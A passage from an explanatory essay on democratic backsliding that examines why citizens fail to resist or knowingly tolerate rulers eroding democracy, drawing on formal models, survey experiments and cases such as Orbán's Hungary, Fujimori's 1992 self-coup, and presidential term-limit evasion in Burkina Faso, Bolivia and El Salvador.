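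A partial retreat could also weaken resistance by dividing the ruler's opponents. Those who came out to stop the full plan may go home satisfied, while others want to stay until he gives up the rest. A protest large enough to defeat the original plan may then be too small to stop what remains of it.

Earlier steps can also change what opponents are able to refuse. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2023 model by William Howell and colleagues in which a legislature can block a new extension of executive power, but the executive keeps whatever the legislature accepted before. Legislators might grant a power because they expect to want it used in an emergency.

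### When resisting gets harder

Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, describes a trade-off between how clear a threat is and how much people can still do about it. When an illiberal party is small, its opponents have many possible allies but little reason to join forces, because they cannot yet tell how dangerous it is. As the party approaches power, the danger becomes clearer, but the party also has more to offer potential allies and its opponents have fewer ways to stop it.

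The same thing can happen after an aspiring autocrat wins office. In fourteen of the sixteen backsliding countries that Kaufman and Haggard studied, the ruling party and its partners controlled the legislature and used it to weaken the courts and other independent agencies. Citizens who waited for clear proof of the government's aims might then have no independent court in which to challenge the government. In Luo and Przeworski's model, each act of manipulation likewise makes a ruler more likely to stay in office after voters have turned against him.

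An invented example shows how rising costs can combine with uncertainty about the future. Suppose a ruler takes power in ten steps, each of which harms a citizen by 2 units. Resisting would stop the current step and all later ones but would not undo earlier ones.

At step one, she would lose 5 by resisting, and she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the ruler will take all the remaining steps. If she does nothing, she loses 2 now and may lose another 18 later. Her expected loss from doing nothing is 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.8, so she does not resist. By step five, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he will take the remaining steps, but she would now lose 8 by resisting. Her expected loss from doing nothing is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so she still does not resist. If he had tried to take everything at the start, she would have resisted, because she would have lost 5 by resisting and 20 by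 doing nothing.

The table assumes that her belief and the cost of resisting both rise by the same amount at each step.

| Step | Chance she gives to all the remaining steps | Expected loss if nobody resists | Cost of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 70% | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 3.8 | 11 |

She comes closest to resisting at step three. By step nine she is almost sure what the ruler is doing, but he has already done most of the damage, so she has little left to save.

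This result depends on the numbers. If she had initially put the chance of the full series above one in six, she would have resisted at step one. If her loss from resisting had stayed at 5, she would have resisted at step two. She would also have much more reason to resist late if removing the ruler restored what he had already taken.

The example also leaves out the coordination problem. Suppose Tomás has the beliefs in the table, while Maria thinks from the start that there is a 50 percent chance of the full series. Her expected loss at step one is 11, so she wants to resist immediately. But if she needs Tomás's help, she has to wait until he agrees with her about the ruler, and by then resisting may do both of them more harm than it would prevent.

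The costs need not rise everywhere at once. Riedl (2025), introducing a volume of fifteen case studies, notes that different forms of backsliding open and close different arenas for opposition. A government may control the courts and most of the press but still face elections it can lose.

### Hungary from 2010

In April 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a little over half the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without help from other parties. A few months earlier, Orbán had told a private meeting that he wanted a single dominant political force to govern for fifteen to twenty years. A weekly published the speech in February 2010, so anyone who followed politics closely could have read it before voting. But Orbán had not campaigned on a new constitution, and many voters mainly wanted to punish the Socialists, whose leader had admitted on a recording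 leaked in 2006 that the party had lied to win an election.

In July 2010 parliament changed the way it nominated judges to the Constitutional Court, so that Fidesz no longer needed the opposition's agreement. Lawyers and opposition politicians could see what this made possible, but most people had little reason to follow a change in nomination rules. In October the court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments in the public sector. Parliament responded by taking away much of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. The court was defending a principle, but it also appeared to be protecting generous payouts to officials.

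A media law in December 2010 set up a regulator, and Fidesz chose all of its members. Journalists protested, and the European Commission objected. Parliament amended some provisions a few months later but kept the regulator. This was the kind of partial retreat that Grillo and Prato describe, though it does not by itself show that voters felt relief.

In April 2011 Hungary's governing parties passed a new constitution by themselves. It lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, and more than 200 judges had to retire early. The government said that judges should follow the same pension rules as everyone else. Nalepa notes that the Constitutional Court had earlier protected judges from investigations into their communist past, which gave Fidesz another reason to offer for replacing them. In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the lower retirement age was unlawful age discrimination.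 By then new people already held many of the posts, and the EU court did not say that the government was trying to control the courts.

Hungary's new election law of December 2011 cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, which many voters welcomed. It also redrew the districts and changed how votes became seats, which helped the largest party. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats. Ingham cites a study of how voters perceived these rule changes to support his claim that partisans can form different beliefs about the same act.

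Many Hungarians understood early on what Orbán was doing. On 2 January 2012 tens of thousands of them protested outside the Budapest opera house while the government celebrated the new constitution inside. Parliament had passed most of the important changes in public, in less than two years. But his opponents lacked agreement from the people who had voted for him, many of whom had heard a reasonable explanation for each change.

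By 2022 Hungary's score for judicial independence had fallen from 3.10 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 4, according to the expert ratings that Kaufman uses. But protests did make the government back down over a per-gigabyte tax on internet use that it proposed in October 2014. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest twice in one week, and Orbán dropped the plan about ten days after the government announced it. Nearly everyone understood the tax and would have had to pay it, so a protester could expect support from people who did not normally protest. Orbán also had much less to lose by abandoning a tax than by giving up control of the courts, so this case does not show how he would have responded to an equally large protest about judges.

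Fidesz won again in 2018 and 2022. On 12 April 2026 it lost to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, and Orbán conceded that night. Tisza won more than two-thirds of the seats, helped by the same kind of winner's bonus that had earlier favoured Fidesz. Five months before the election, Kaufman had listed Hungary among the countries where democracy had "collapsed entirely". A Carnegie Endowment report from the same month as Kaufman's list covered twenty-five backsliding countries and counted Hungary among the nine where erosion was continuing.

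The result is evidence against the strong claim that resistance becomes impossible as people lose the means to resist. Fidesz had made itself harder to remove, but voters still had an election with a fixed date and a count they trusted. As in Fearon's theory, they could act together without agreeing on which of Orbán's measures had gone too far. They also had a single opposition party to vote for, which they had lacked for most of his time in office.

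Magyar rose to prominence through a scandal that was easy to understand. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse at a state-run home, and she resigned within days. The pardon was within her legal powers, but it offended many Fidesz supporters as well as the opposition, so it could give people who disagreed about the constitution a shared reason to turn against the government.

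Because Orbán left office after losing, the election does not show whether Hungarians would have protested if he had refused. He may have expected them to resist, or he may have seen no way to dispute such a large defeat. The result also does not show that voters had come to see the earlier changes as a threat to democracy. Prices had risen sharply since 2022, the economy had barely grown, and Magyar campaigned heavily on corruption and public services. Some who voted against Orbán in 2026 may have known for years what he had done to the courts and the press, and accepted it while they were satisfied with the rest of his record.

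## When people see the violation and tolerate it

Voting against Orbán took much less courage than facing soldiers. A voter marks her ballot in secret and risks nothing if her neighbours vote the other way. She may still have to coordinate with other opposition voters if the opposition is split among several parties. But when a ruler who has weakened the courts wins most of the vote in an honest count, the fear of being the only one to protest can't explain why people chose him.

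Perhaps many citizens recognise the damage to democracy and accept it because they get something they value more. The political scientist Milan Svolik developed this explanation in 2020. He argues that voters care about democracy but also about their party and its policies, and will give up some democracy for these. In that case, democratic erosion could succeed even if every citizen knew exactly what all the others thought.

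### What a vote for democracy costs

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, put this trade-off into a formula. With a single policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

−a(x − y)² − dM

Here x is the policy she wants and y is the one the candidate offers. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. The weights a and d measure how much she cares about policy and about democracy.

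Suppose policies run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, and the two candidates stand at 3 and 7. Let a be 1 and d be 8. If both candidates respect democracy, everyone to the right of 5 votes for the right-wing candidate. If he then promises to ignore the courts, he loses the voters between 5 and 6. A voter at 5.5 gets a payoff of −10.25 from him and −6.25 from his opponent, so she switches. A voter at 6.5 gets −8.25 from him and −12.25 from his opponent, so she stays with him, although she minds the attack on the courts as much as the voter who switched.

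If the candidates move apart, to 1 and 9, he loses only the voters between 5 and 5.5, because the alternative is now worse for everyone on his side. He loses even fewer if most voters hold strong views and few are near the middle.

In Svolik's 2020 model, as Grillo and colleagues describe it, the incumbent also decides how much to manipulate the election. Manipulation wins him votes from uninformed people and loses him votes from informed people who value fair elections. When enough informed voters hold extreme views, he does best by manipulating. His policies then have the same effect as the share that Weingast's ruler gives one group to stand aside while he exploits the other.

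### Testing the trade-off

In August and September 2018, Graham and Svolik showed 1,691 American voters 16 pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. They randomly assigned each candidate's party, policies and personal details. In seven of the pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The opponent had a harmless entry in the same place in their profile, such as service on a scheduling committee. In four other pairs, both candidates had harmless entries, and the last five pairs tested variations.

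Most respondents could recognise the violations. One to three weeks earlier, they had rated a list of political practices, and the vast majority had called these violations undemocratic.

Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50 to 38.3 percent. In pairs that resembled real elections, with the usual combinations of party and policy, the loss was only 3.5 points. When the undemocratic candidate belonged to the respondent's own party, support fell from 63.1 to 54.8 percent, so about 13 in every 100 supporters withdrew their support. Undemocratic candidates from the other party lost about a third of the respondents who would otherwise have crossed over to vote for them. Republicans and Democrats showed this double standard about equally.

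The results also fit the model's predictions about polarisation. When the candidates' policies were the same or their differences cancelled out, 15.9 percent of respondents abandoned the undemocratic candidate, and that share fell as the platforms moved apart. Graham and Svolik estimated that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points in an electorate of centrists but only 3 in an electorate of people who strongly preferred one candidate's policies.

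Nobody in this experiment needed anyone else's help, so a failure to coordinate can't explain the choices. Even a loss of 3.5 points would defeat a candidate in an evenly divided district. The penalty's small size matters most where one party is so far ahead that its candidates can lose that much and still win.

The violations were also mild compared with a coup. Graham and Svolik chose measures that a partisan could defend, such as a redrawn electoral map that gave the candidate's party two extra seats. Candidates lost 16.1 points for calling for the prosecution of journalists and 10.2 for calling for a ban on a political group's rallies. They lost even more for underpaying their taxes or having extramarital affairs. None of the candidates proposed to cancel an election, so the experiment does not show how many people would tolerate that.

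Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's May 2017 vote for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. On the eve of the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had been questioning him about health care. The attack dominated the news that evening, and the state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements. Most voters had already cast absentee ballots, so Graham and Svolik compared how the absentee vote and the election-day vote had changed since the previous election. Voters punished Gianforte by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by 50.2 to 44.1 percent.

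The assault was very public, yet strong partisans did not turn against him. Hitting a reporter does not remove a limit on power, however, so their loyalty may be better evidence of how they judge character than of how they would treat an attack on the constitution.

### What later experiments found

Other experiments have confirmed that undemocratic candidates usually lose some votes, but how many depends heavily on the choice researchers offer. A meta-analysis by Scoggins (2022), *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, found that respondents reliably punished such candidates on average, but warned that the average hides an important subset of contests. In another set of experiments, letting people vote in several races at once raised the penalty from 11 to 17.9 percent. A voter who can support her party elsewhere on the ballot gives up less by voting against one of its candidates.

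In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) points out that voters who tolerate one violation may be waiting for clearer evidence of the offender's intentions before removing him. Yeung asked 4,234 Americans about a fictional governor who shared their party and policies and broke democratic rules step by step. They had several chances to remove him in a recall election, and a majority eventually voted to do so.

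Respondents removed the governor sooner when his violations went from severe to mild than when he committed the same acts in the opposite order. Mixing severe and mild acts protected him about as well as building up gradually. The result counts against the idea that a leader gains by frightening people and then easing off. However, Grillo and Prato's leader backs down from an attack he has begun, while Yeung's governor kept committing new violations.

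Yeung's respondents seem much more willing to defend democracy than Graham and Svolik's, perhaps partly because they judged a single governor without having to choose an opponent whose policies they disliked.

Surveys may also exaggerate how severely people punish politicians. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but none in field experiments, which inform real voters before real elections. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) likewise found no overall effect of information campaigns in six field experiments. These studies did not concern attacks on democracy, and some voters may have ignored or distrusted what researchers told them. But if the gap is similar for attacks on democracy, even 3.5 points may overestimate the penalty.

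### When voters care only about policy

The voters in Svolik's model dislike manipulation for its own sake, but Luo and Przeworski show that people can tolerate or oppose it for purely practical reasons. Voters in their model care only about getting the policies they want, and value fair elections as a way to replace a government that fails them. In each period, the incumbent can tilt the rules to make himself harder to remove. His challengers are sometimes ideal for the voters and sometimes extreme.

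A two-year example shows why voters might agree to this. Suppose their loss each year is the square of the distance between the policy they want and the one they get. The incumbent is 0.3 away, so they lose 0.09 a year under him. This year's challenger is an extremist who is 1 away. If they keep the incumbent, he will make himself impossible to remove, and they will lose 0.18 over the two years. If they choose the extremist, they will lose 1 this year, and next year they are equally likely to be offered an ideal candidate or another extremist. Their expected loss is then 1.5, so they keep the incumbent even though they know he will make himself impossible to remove.

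If he were 0.9 away, keeping him would give them a loss of 1.62, so they would choose the extremist now and hope for someone better next year.

When an incumbent is that unpopular, he attacks democracy because he expects to lose a fair election. Voters foresee the attack and oppose him even when the challenger is worse, so he gains nothing by respecting democracy. He survives only if he has already tilted the rules far enough to stay in office against their will. Luo and Przeworski contrast this with the case of a popular incumbent, in which citizens "knowingly consent to erosion of democracy".

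Democracy is safe in their model when voters find the competing politicians neither very appealing nor very unappealing. An incumbent in this middle range can lose his job by breaking the rules and has a reasonable chance of keeping it if he obeys them. Voters must also give the more appealing incumbents some security in office, presumably so that they have less reason to grab more.

The model treats the electorate as a single decision maker, so neither danger involves a failure to coordinate. The unpopular incumbent is also a problem for the coordination theory, because citizens who would remove a ruler whatever he did can't deter him by promising to resist a transgression. In Fearon's model, citizens avoid this problem by leaving the ruler a share worth protecting.

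### Peru, April 1992

Fujimori's self-coup had almost every feature that should help people resist. On the evening of 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, suspending the constitution and reorganising the courts. Soldiers surrounded Congress and entered newspaper offices and radio stations.

Most Peruvians approved of the coup. Polls put his support at a little over 50 percent before it and about 80 percent after. About 70 percent supported closing Congress, and even more supported purging the courts. Members of Congress met in private and swore in a vice president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful head of state, but no large crowd came out to defend him.

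Peru had been through years of violence by the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, and prices had risen more than seventyfold in 1990. Many people blamed the established parties, which controlled Congress, and considered the judges corrupt. Fujimori said both were stopping him from fixing the country.

In a 2024 model by Gratton and Lee, which Grillo and colleagues describe, voters value liberty but prefer an authoritarian leader when they think an emergency is likely enough, because only he can deal with it. Once in power, he can censor the news to keep them afraid, so he may stay longer than they would want if they knew the truth.

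Some Peruvians may have hidden their real opinions from pollsters while soldiers were on the streets. But Fujimori won nearly two-thirds of the valid vote in 1995, so it is hard to believe that most of his support was fake. By then police had captured the Shining Path's leader and inflation had fallen sharply. Foreign governments did more than protesters to limit the self-coup. The United States suspended aid, and under pressure from other governments in the Americas, Fujimori agreed to hold elections for a new constituent congress in November 1992.

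Ingham's theory can accommodate Peru because it requires many conditional defenders, and the polls suggest that there were few. But the case refutes the simpler claim that people will resist whenever a violation is clear and public. In South Korea, Yoon announced his self-coup in much the same way, but his approval rating was about 20 percent, while Fujimori's was more than 50. Once the press published the Peruvian polls, they may even have discouraged Fujimori's opponents, as the cheering crowds in Gabon could have done there.

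### Seeing the same act differently

Fujimori's supporters may not have thought they were giving up democracy. Someone who believed that Congress served only corrupt parties could have seen its closure as a victory for the people. Krishnarajan (2023) argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* that people often reason this way, avoiding a conflict between democracy and the policies they want by changing what they count as democratic.

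Krishnarajan presented about 3,300 Americans with invented politicians whose behaviour was either ordinary or undemocratic and served either a left-wing or a right-wing policy. Hosting a dinner for a campaign group, for example, is ordinary whether the group wants more immigration or less. Respondents said how democratic the behaviour was and explained their answers.

Respondents rated ordinary behaviour, which broke no rules, as more democratic when they agreed with the policy. Right-wing respondents did not seem to recognise undemocratic behaviour as undemocratic when it served a right-wing policy, although they condemned the same behaviour on the left. They rated undemocratic right-wing behaviour at least as democratic as ordinary left-wing behaviour. Left-wing respondents were just as biased in the other direction.

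In their written explanations, some people ignored the violation and talked about the policy. Others treated whatever they thought was good for the country as democratic. Krishnarajan repeated the main part of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies and found the same bias. It was less common in old, well-functioning democracies than in those that had recently backslid.

If this is right, many people who seem to tolerate a violation do not see it as one. That would also explain how Graham and Svolik's respondents could call a practice undemocratic in an abstract list and still vote for a candidate who supported it. But some of Krishnarajan's respondents may have used "democratic" as praise, and might have admitted that a rule had been broken if asked directly. Research by Kristian Frederiksen, which Yeung discusses, suggests that partisans can still tell when their own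 side behaves undemocratically, but that this often doesn't change their vote.

People may also have had different ideas of democracy from the start. PoliSciData summarises an experiment in Poland in which Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen classified people by how strongly they endorsed liberal principles such as minority rights and the rule of law. These ideas affected whether people recognised and punished violations. A voter who thinks democracy means the majority gets its way can support a government that overrules judges without compromising her principles.

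If supporters persuade themselves that nothing is wrong, a bright line could make that harder by leaving less room for interpretation. It would do much less to change the minds of people who already know that their leader has broken the rules and think the result is worth it. They might respond more to a moderate opponent, because they would give up less by switching.

### When bystanders blame the protesters

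People who tolerate a violation may also resent those who object to it. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) models a population with three kinds of behaviour. Disruptors break democratic norms, defenders confront the disruptors, and non-punishers don't punish the disruptors but do penalise the defenders. Behaviours that do better than average spread, as they might if people copied whoever was succeeding.

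Topaz assumes that defenders would beat disruptors if they were the only two groups. But non-punishers do better than defenders because they avoid the effort of defending institutions. As non-punishers replace defenders, disruptors face less punishment for breaking norms and become common, until defenders return and drive them back. With some payoffs this cycle repeats forever, and each period of disruption lasts longer than the one before.

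With other payoffs, non-punishers can also spread among disruptors, and defenders may disappear for good. They do so when c, the rate at which a few non-punishers would grow in a population of disruptors, reaches

c* = bg/(g + a)

Here b is the rate at which a small group of defenders would grow among disruptors, g is the rate at which a small group of disruptors would grow among non-punishers, and a is the rate at which a small group of defenders would decline among non-punishers. If b, g and a are all 1, the threshold is 0.5, so defenders can die out even when they would grow among disruptors twice as fast as non-punishers would.

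Topaz acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the assumption that the same people excuse norm-breaking and penalise those who confront it. The evidence for the two tendencies comes from separate studies, and the studies of confrontation mostly concern incivility, violence or extreme tactics, not peaceful protest.

If the assumption holds, tolerance would also make coordination harder for everyone else. In the example of the 100 citizens, if neighbours' disapproval raised the loss for a failed protest from 3 to 4, each protester would need to be 80 percent sure of success instead of 75 percent.

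### Parties that fear retaliation

Rulers may hold back even if most citizens would let them go further. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine argue in *Democracy by Deterrence* that a party may leave the electoral rules alone because it fears what its rival would do with the same powers. Each party can see what the other does and respond when it next holds office, so neither has to guess how many people will join a protest.

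In Grillo and colleagues' model, two parties each have an even chance of winning office in every period, unless the one in power tilts the rules. Both refrain as long as neither has tilted the rules before. After the first violation, both tilt the rules whenever they can. In the model, this restraint lasts only if each party has limited power to tilt the rules and the two have similar power.

Suppose each party could raise its chance of staying in office from 50 to 70 percent. If both did so, each would still govern half the time in the long run. But suppose party A could raise its chance to 90 percent and party B only to 60. A would lose office after one term in ten and B after four in ten, so A would govern 80 percent of the time and have little reason to fear a fight over the rules.

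Helmke and colleagues think the United States has moved toward the unequal case. The law allows practices such as gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party) and strict voter identification, which affect some social groups more than others. Those groups now vote heavily for one party. In the University of Rochester's article *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, Kroeger says this gives Republicans more legal room to disenfranchise their opponents' supporters. Helmke and colleagues document the growing difference between the parties' opportunities and strategies, but they don't claim to have ruled out other causes.

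In August 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts to gain about five seats, although California's governor had threatened to retaliate. California carried out the threat in November, when its voters approved a map meant to gain Democrats about as many seats. Many Californians who disliked gerrymandering presumably voted for the map because Texas Republicans had redrawn theirs first.

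An opposition party can also restrain a ruler by calling people onto the streets, but it may raise false alarms because it stands to take his place. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Miller in which the opposition is tempted to call on citizens even when the ruler has done nothing wrong, if they are too ready to mobilise. A ruler who expects a revolt whether or not he obeys the rules then has less reason to obey them.

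### Telling tolerance from failed coordination

A lack of protest looks the same whether people approve of the ruler, don't think he has done anything wrong, or are waiting for others to protest first. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by asking people what they think of an act and what they believe others think of it.

| | Failed coordination | Knowing tolerance | Rationalisation |
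|---|---|---|---|
| Do most people think the act broke the rules? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do most people want the ruler stopped? | Yes | No | No |
| Do people expect enough others to resist? | No | No | No |
| Would more publicity bring out a crowd? | It could | Probably not | Probably not |

All three explanations predict that people will expect little resistance, so a survey of expectations alone would not distinguish them. A large gap between what people want and what they think others want would be more informative. If 70 percent of citizens objected to an act but believed that only 40 percent did, they might be able to resist if they learned the truth. There would be no such hidden majority if 30 percent objected and everyone knew it.

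*The Subversion Dilemma* measures partisans' fears about what their opponents will do to democracy. Those fears don't quite test the coordination theory, which depends on whether people expect others to help defend democracy.

An experiment on publicity would have to give everyone the same facts about a violation and vary only what they were told about who else knew. One group could read a report about a governor who had ignored a court order, and the other could read the same report and learn that everyone in the state had just seen it too. If the second group were no more opposed to the governor but expected a larger protest and were more willing to join it, that would support the coordination theory. The Montana study cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of publicity, because election-day voters learned about the assault and its publicity at the same time. The field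 experiments that Dunning and colleagues pooled addressed a different question, whether information changes votes.

Publicity should not always help, even if the coordination theory is right. People who overestimate how many others share their anger would become less willing to protest if they learned the truth. Some people may also become less willing to protest when they expect a larger turnout, as the Hong Kong students did when they heard that more of their peers planned to march. An experiment would therefore need to measure how much support each person expected beforehand, and whether they would rather join a large protest or leave it to others.

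## Presidential term limits as a test of bright lines

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a real president, but term limits offer another way to test bright lines. Many constitutions cap the number of terms a president can serve, and that rule is about as clear as a legal limit can be. Everyone can work out years ahead when the president has to leave, and can see whether he has left. If bright lines help people resist together, presidents should find term limits unusually hard to break.

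Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, argue that the clarity of term limits very likely makes them easier to enforce. They find that leaders in consolidated democracies obey the limits remarkably often. But those countries also tend to have independent courts and strong parties, so other countries provide a harder test of whether clarity helps.

### How presidents get around the limit

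Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at every case they could find between 2000 and August 2018 in which a president's last permitted term was due to end. They found 234 cases in 106 countries and used news reports and earlier research to check whether anyone had tried to extend the president's stay. They counted 60 attempts, six of which would have benefited a past or future president instead of the current one. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to keep power, and outside the strongest democracies the share was about half.

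None of them simply ignored the constitution. Earlier presidents sometimes did, and Versteeg and colleagues cite nine cases, from Costa Rica in 1870 to Eritrea in 1993. Since 2000, presidents have looked for a method they could defend as lawful.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get a court to reinterpret or remove the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
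| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |

Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, including that of Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade, although he lost the 2012 election after persuading a court to let him run again.

Public resistance defeated twelve of the fifteen failed amendments. Four of those presidents backed down quickly, while the other eight pressed on, often by harassing their opponents. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party stopped him. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to block an attempt, ruling in 2010 that Álvaro Uribe could not hold a referendum on a third term. Courts helped presidents far more often than they hindered them, and played some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts.

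Versteeg and colleagues explain the resistance much as Weingast would. An amendment is highly visible, so it gives students, unions, churches and rival parties a focal point. In Malawi in 2002, a proposal to abolish the term limit fell three votes short in parliament. The president's side then asked for just one extra term, but by then an opposition coalition had formed, and the proposal never reached a vote. The milder proposal did worse than the first because people had already seen how many others objected.

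China is harder to interpret. Its government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without changing the text, but in 2018 it amended the constitution to remove the presidential term limit. This suggests that a clear rule is harder to ignore than a vague one. But Versteeg and colleagues also think Xi Jinping was unlikely to meet any resistance, so fear of popular resistance can't easily explain the amendment. He may have cared more about what senior party members would accept, as the leader in Myerson's model does about his captains, or he may have wanted the appearance of legality for other reasons.

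The success rate of attempts probably understates how well term limits work, because presidents who expect to fail tend not to try. Ghana's Jerry Rawlings admitted that he had wanted to stay but didn't try because he knew he would never succeed. But the share of failures due to resistance may be too high. The researchers decided whether an informal proposal counted as an attempt partly by whether it had caused unrest, so they could have missed some that were abandoned without any. They say this affected only a few cases.

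Presidents have kept using the same methods since 2018. Russia amended its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin's earlier terms no longer counted. In Côte d'Ivoire, Alassane Ouattara argued that a new constitution had restarted his count, and he won a third term in 2020 and a fourth in 2025. Guinea's Alpha Condé won a third term in the same way, but soldiers overthrew him a year later. In February 2024, after deadly protests, Senegal's Constitutional Council did better than most courts by overturning a ten-month postponement of the presidential election. These prominent cases are not a full count, so they don't show whether evasion has become easier.

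### Burkina Faso, 2014

Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso since a coup in 1987. The country dropped its presidential term limit in 1997. It adopted a new limit of two five-year terms in 2000, but he successfully argued that his earlier years didn't count. By 2014 he was nearing the end of his second term under the new limit and wanted the National Assembly to change the rules again.

Compaoré seemed to have enough votes to pass the amendment. But in January several prominent allies had left him and founded an opposition party, and tens of thousands of people protested against it. On 30 October, the day of the vote, a crowd stormed the parliament building and set it on fire. He withdrew the amendment and resigned the next day, after the army had turned against him.

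Protesters acted when Compaoré asked legislators to change a clear term limit, before he had violated it. Because the vote was scheduled, everyone also knew when and where to gather.

The 2014 uprising against Blaise Compaoré in Burkina Faso is good evidence for the coordination theory, though the theory doesn't explain why people stopped him then and not in 1997 or 2005. By 2014 he had lost allies, and many people were tired of him after 27 years. When well-known supporters defected, they also showed others how unpopular he had become. Little and colleagues think this kind of information leads people to protest.

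Burundi shows what can happen when the ruler keeps control of the security forces. In 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza claimed that his first term did not count toward the term limit because legislators, not voters, had chosen him. The Constitutional Court agreed shortly after its vice president fled the country, citing death threats. People protested and some officers attempted a coup, but Nkurunziza crushed the coup and stayed in office.

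### Bolivia, 2016 to 2019

Bolivia's 2009 constitution allowed a president two consecutive terms. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that Evo Morales's first term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution, so he could run again in 2014. He then asked voters to let him run once more in 2019, and 51.3 percent voted against it in a referendum on 21 February 2016.

The limit was now even clearer, because the whole country had seen the result of a vote on that exact question. But in November 2017 the constitutional court removed it. The court held that term limits violated the right to take part in politics, which international human rights treaties protect. It also claimed that the constitution's drafters had never wanted a limit and had accepted one only as a compromise. Voters elect the court's judges, but the legislature chooses the candidates by a two-thirds vote,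 and Morales's party dominated the legislature.

The ruling gave his supporters a respectable answer to accusations that he was breaking the rules. The number of terms he had served was still clear, but people now disagreed about whether it mattered.

Morales's opponents marched under the slogan "Bolivia said no" and named their movement 21F after the date of the referendum. They held strikes in December 2018, when the electoral tribunal accepted his candidacy, but he stayed on the ballot. Much larger protests followed the election of 20 October 2019. Officials stopped publishing the preliminary count while Morales was still short of the ten-point lead he needed to avoid a runoff. When they resumed about a day later, his lead was just over ten points. After three weeks of protests and strikes, police units mutinied, election auditors from the Organization of American States reported serious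 irregularities, and the head of the army urged Morales to resign, which he did on 10 November.

Other researchers later disputed some of the statistical evidence of fraud. So the largest crowds protested an event whose facts were less clear than those of the court ruling, which had openly set aside a referendum result. One reason may be that in 2017 Morales's opponents could still hope to beat him at the next election, and after October 2019 they could not. Everyone also learned of the interrupted count on the same night, which Fearon's theory would suggest helped them coordinate.

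Voters' tolerance is also part of the explanation. According to the official results, 47 percent of voters chose Morales in 2019, and nearly all of them must have known about the referendum.

### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms and obliged citizens to rise up if anyone violated the principle of alternation in the presidency. This made the term limit about as explicit a focal point for resistance as a constitution can create.

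President Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in the legislature in early 2021. The new legislators took their seats on 1 May and that day dismissed and replaced all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In September the new judges ruled on a clause that barred anyone who had been president in the "immediately preceding" period from running. They decided that for the 2024 election this meant the term before Bukele's own, so he could run again if he stepped aside six months before the next term began.

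Thousands of people marched in the capital that month against this ruling and other policies, including the adoption of bitcoin as legal tender. The protests did not grow into a lasting movement. In March 2022 Bukele began a campaign of mass arrests against the country's gangs, and the murder rate fell to a small fraction of its earlier level. He won the February 2024 election with about 85 percent of the valid vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to abolish the limit and lengthen the presidential term from five years to six.

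Voters' tolerance explains Bukele's re-election much better than failed coordination does, because they could object safely by secret ballot and very few did. The evidence from 2025 is less clear, because by then police had detained tens of thousands of people under emergency powers and had recently arrested some of Bukele's best-known critics. People who didn't protest after the amendment may have approved of it or may have been afraid.

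Popularity alone does not decide whether a president stays past a term limit. Some reports put Uribe's approval in Colombia at 90 percent, yet he left office after the court ruled against him. The judges had voted 7–2 that his referendum had procedural defects, and 5–4 that a third term would in effect replace the constitution, which only a constituent assembly could do. Bukele never faced such a ruling, because his party had already replaced the judges.

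### Moving the line and going around it

A ruler who gets a term limit changed or reinterpreted before he reaches it never has to violate it openly. Courts have helped in several ways. In 2009 Nicaragua's Supreme Court reasoned that constitutional values outrank constitutional rules, and that a limit on presidents but not on legislators violated equality. In 2015 Honduras's court also relied on human rights treaties to remove a limit. People who trust the court then see the president's next term as legal, while others see it as a violation. As Ingham fears, each side may come to doubt that the other cares about the rules.

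Another court can sometimes redraw the line. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in an advisory opinion that presidents have no human right to indefinite re-election. Bolivia's constitutional court did not abandon its earlier position until late 2023, four years after Morales left office.

Some constitutions have tried to make term limits harder to change. Honduras's constitution removed from office anyone who proposed changing the relevant article, but the Supreme Court set the limit aside. Niger's constitution banned any amendment of its term limit. When the constitutional court enforced the ban in 2009 by ruling against a referendum to remove the limit, President Mamadou Tandja replaced the judges and held the vote. The army overthrew him the following February.

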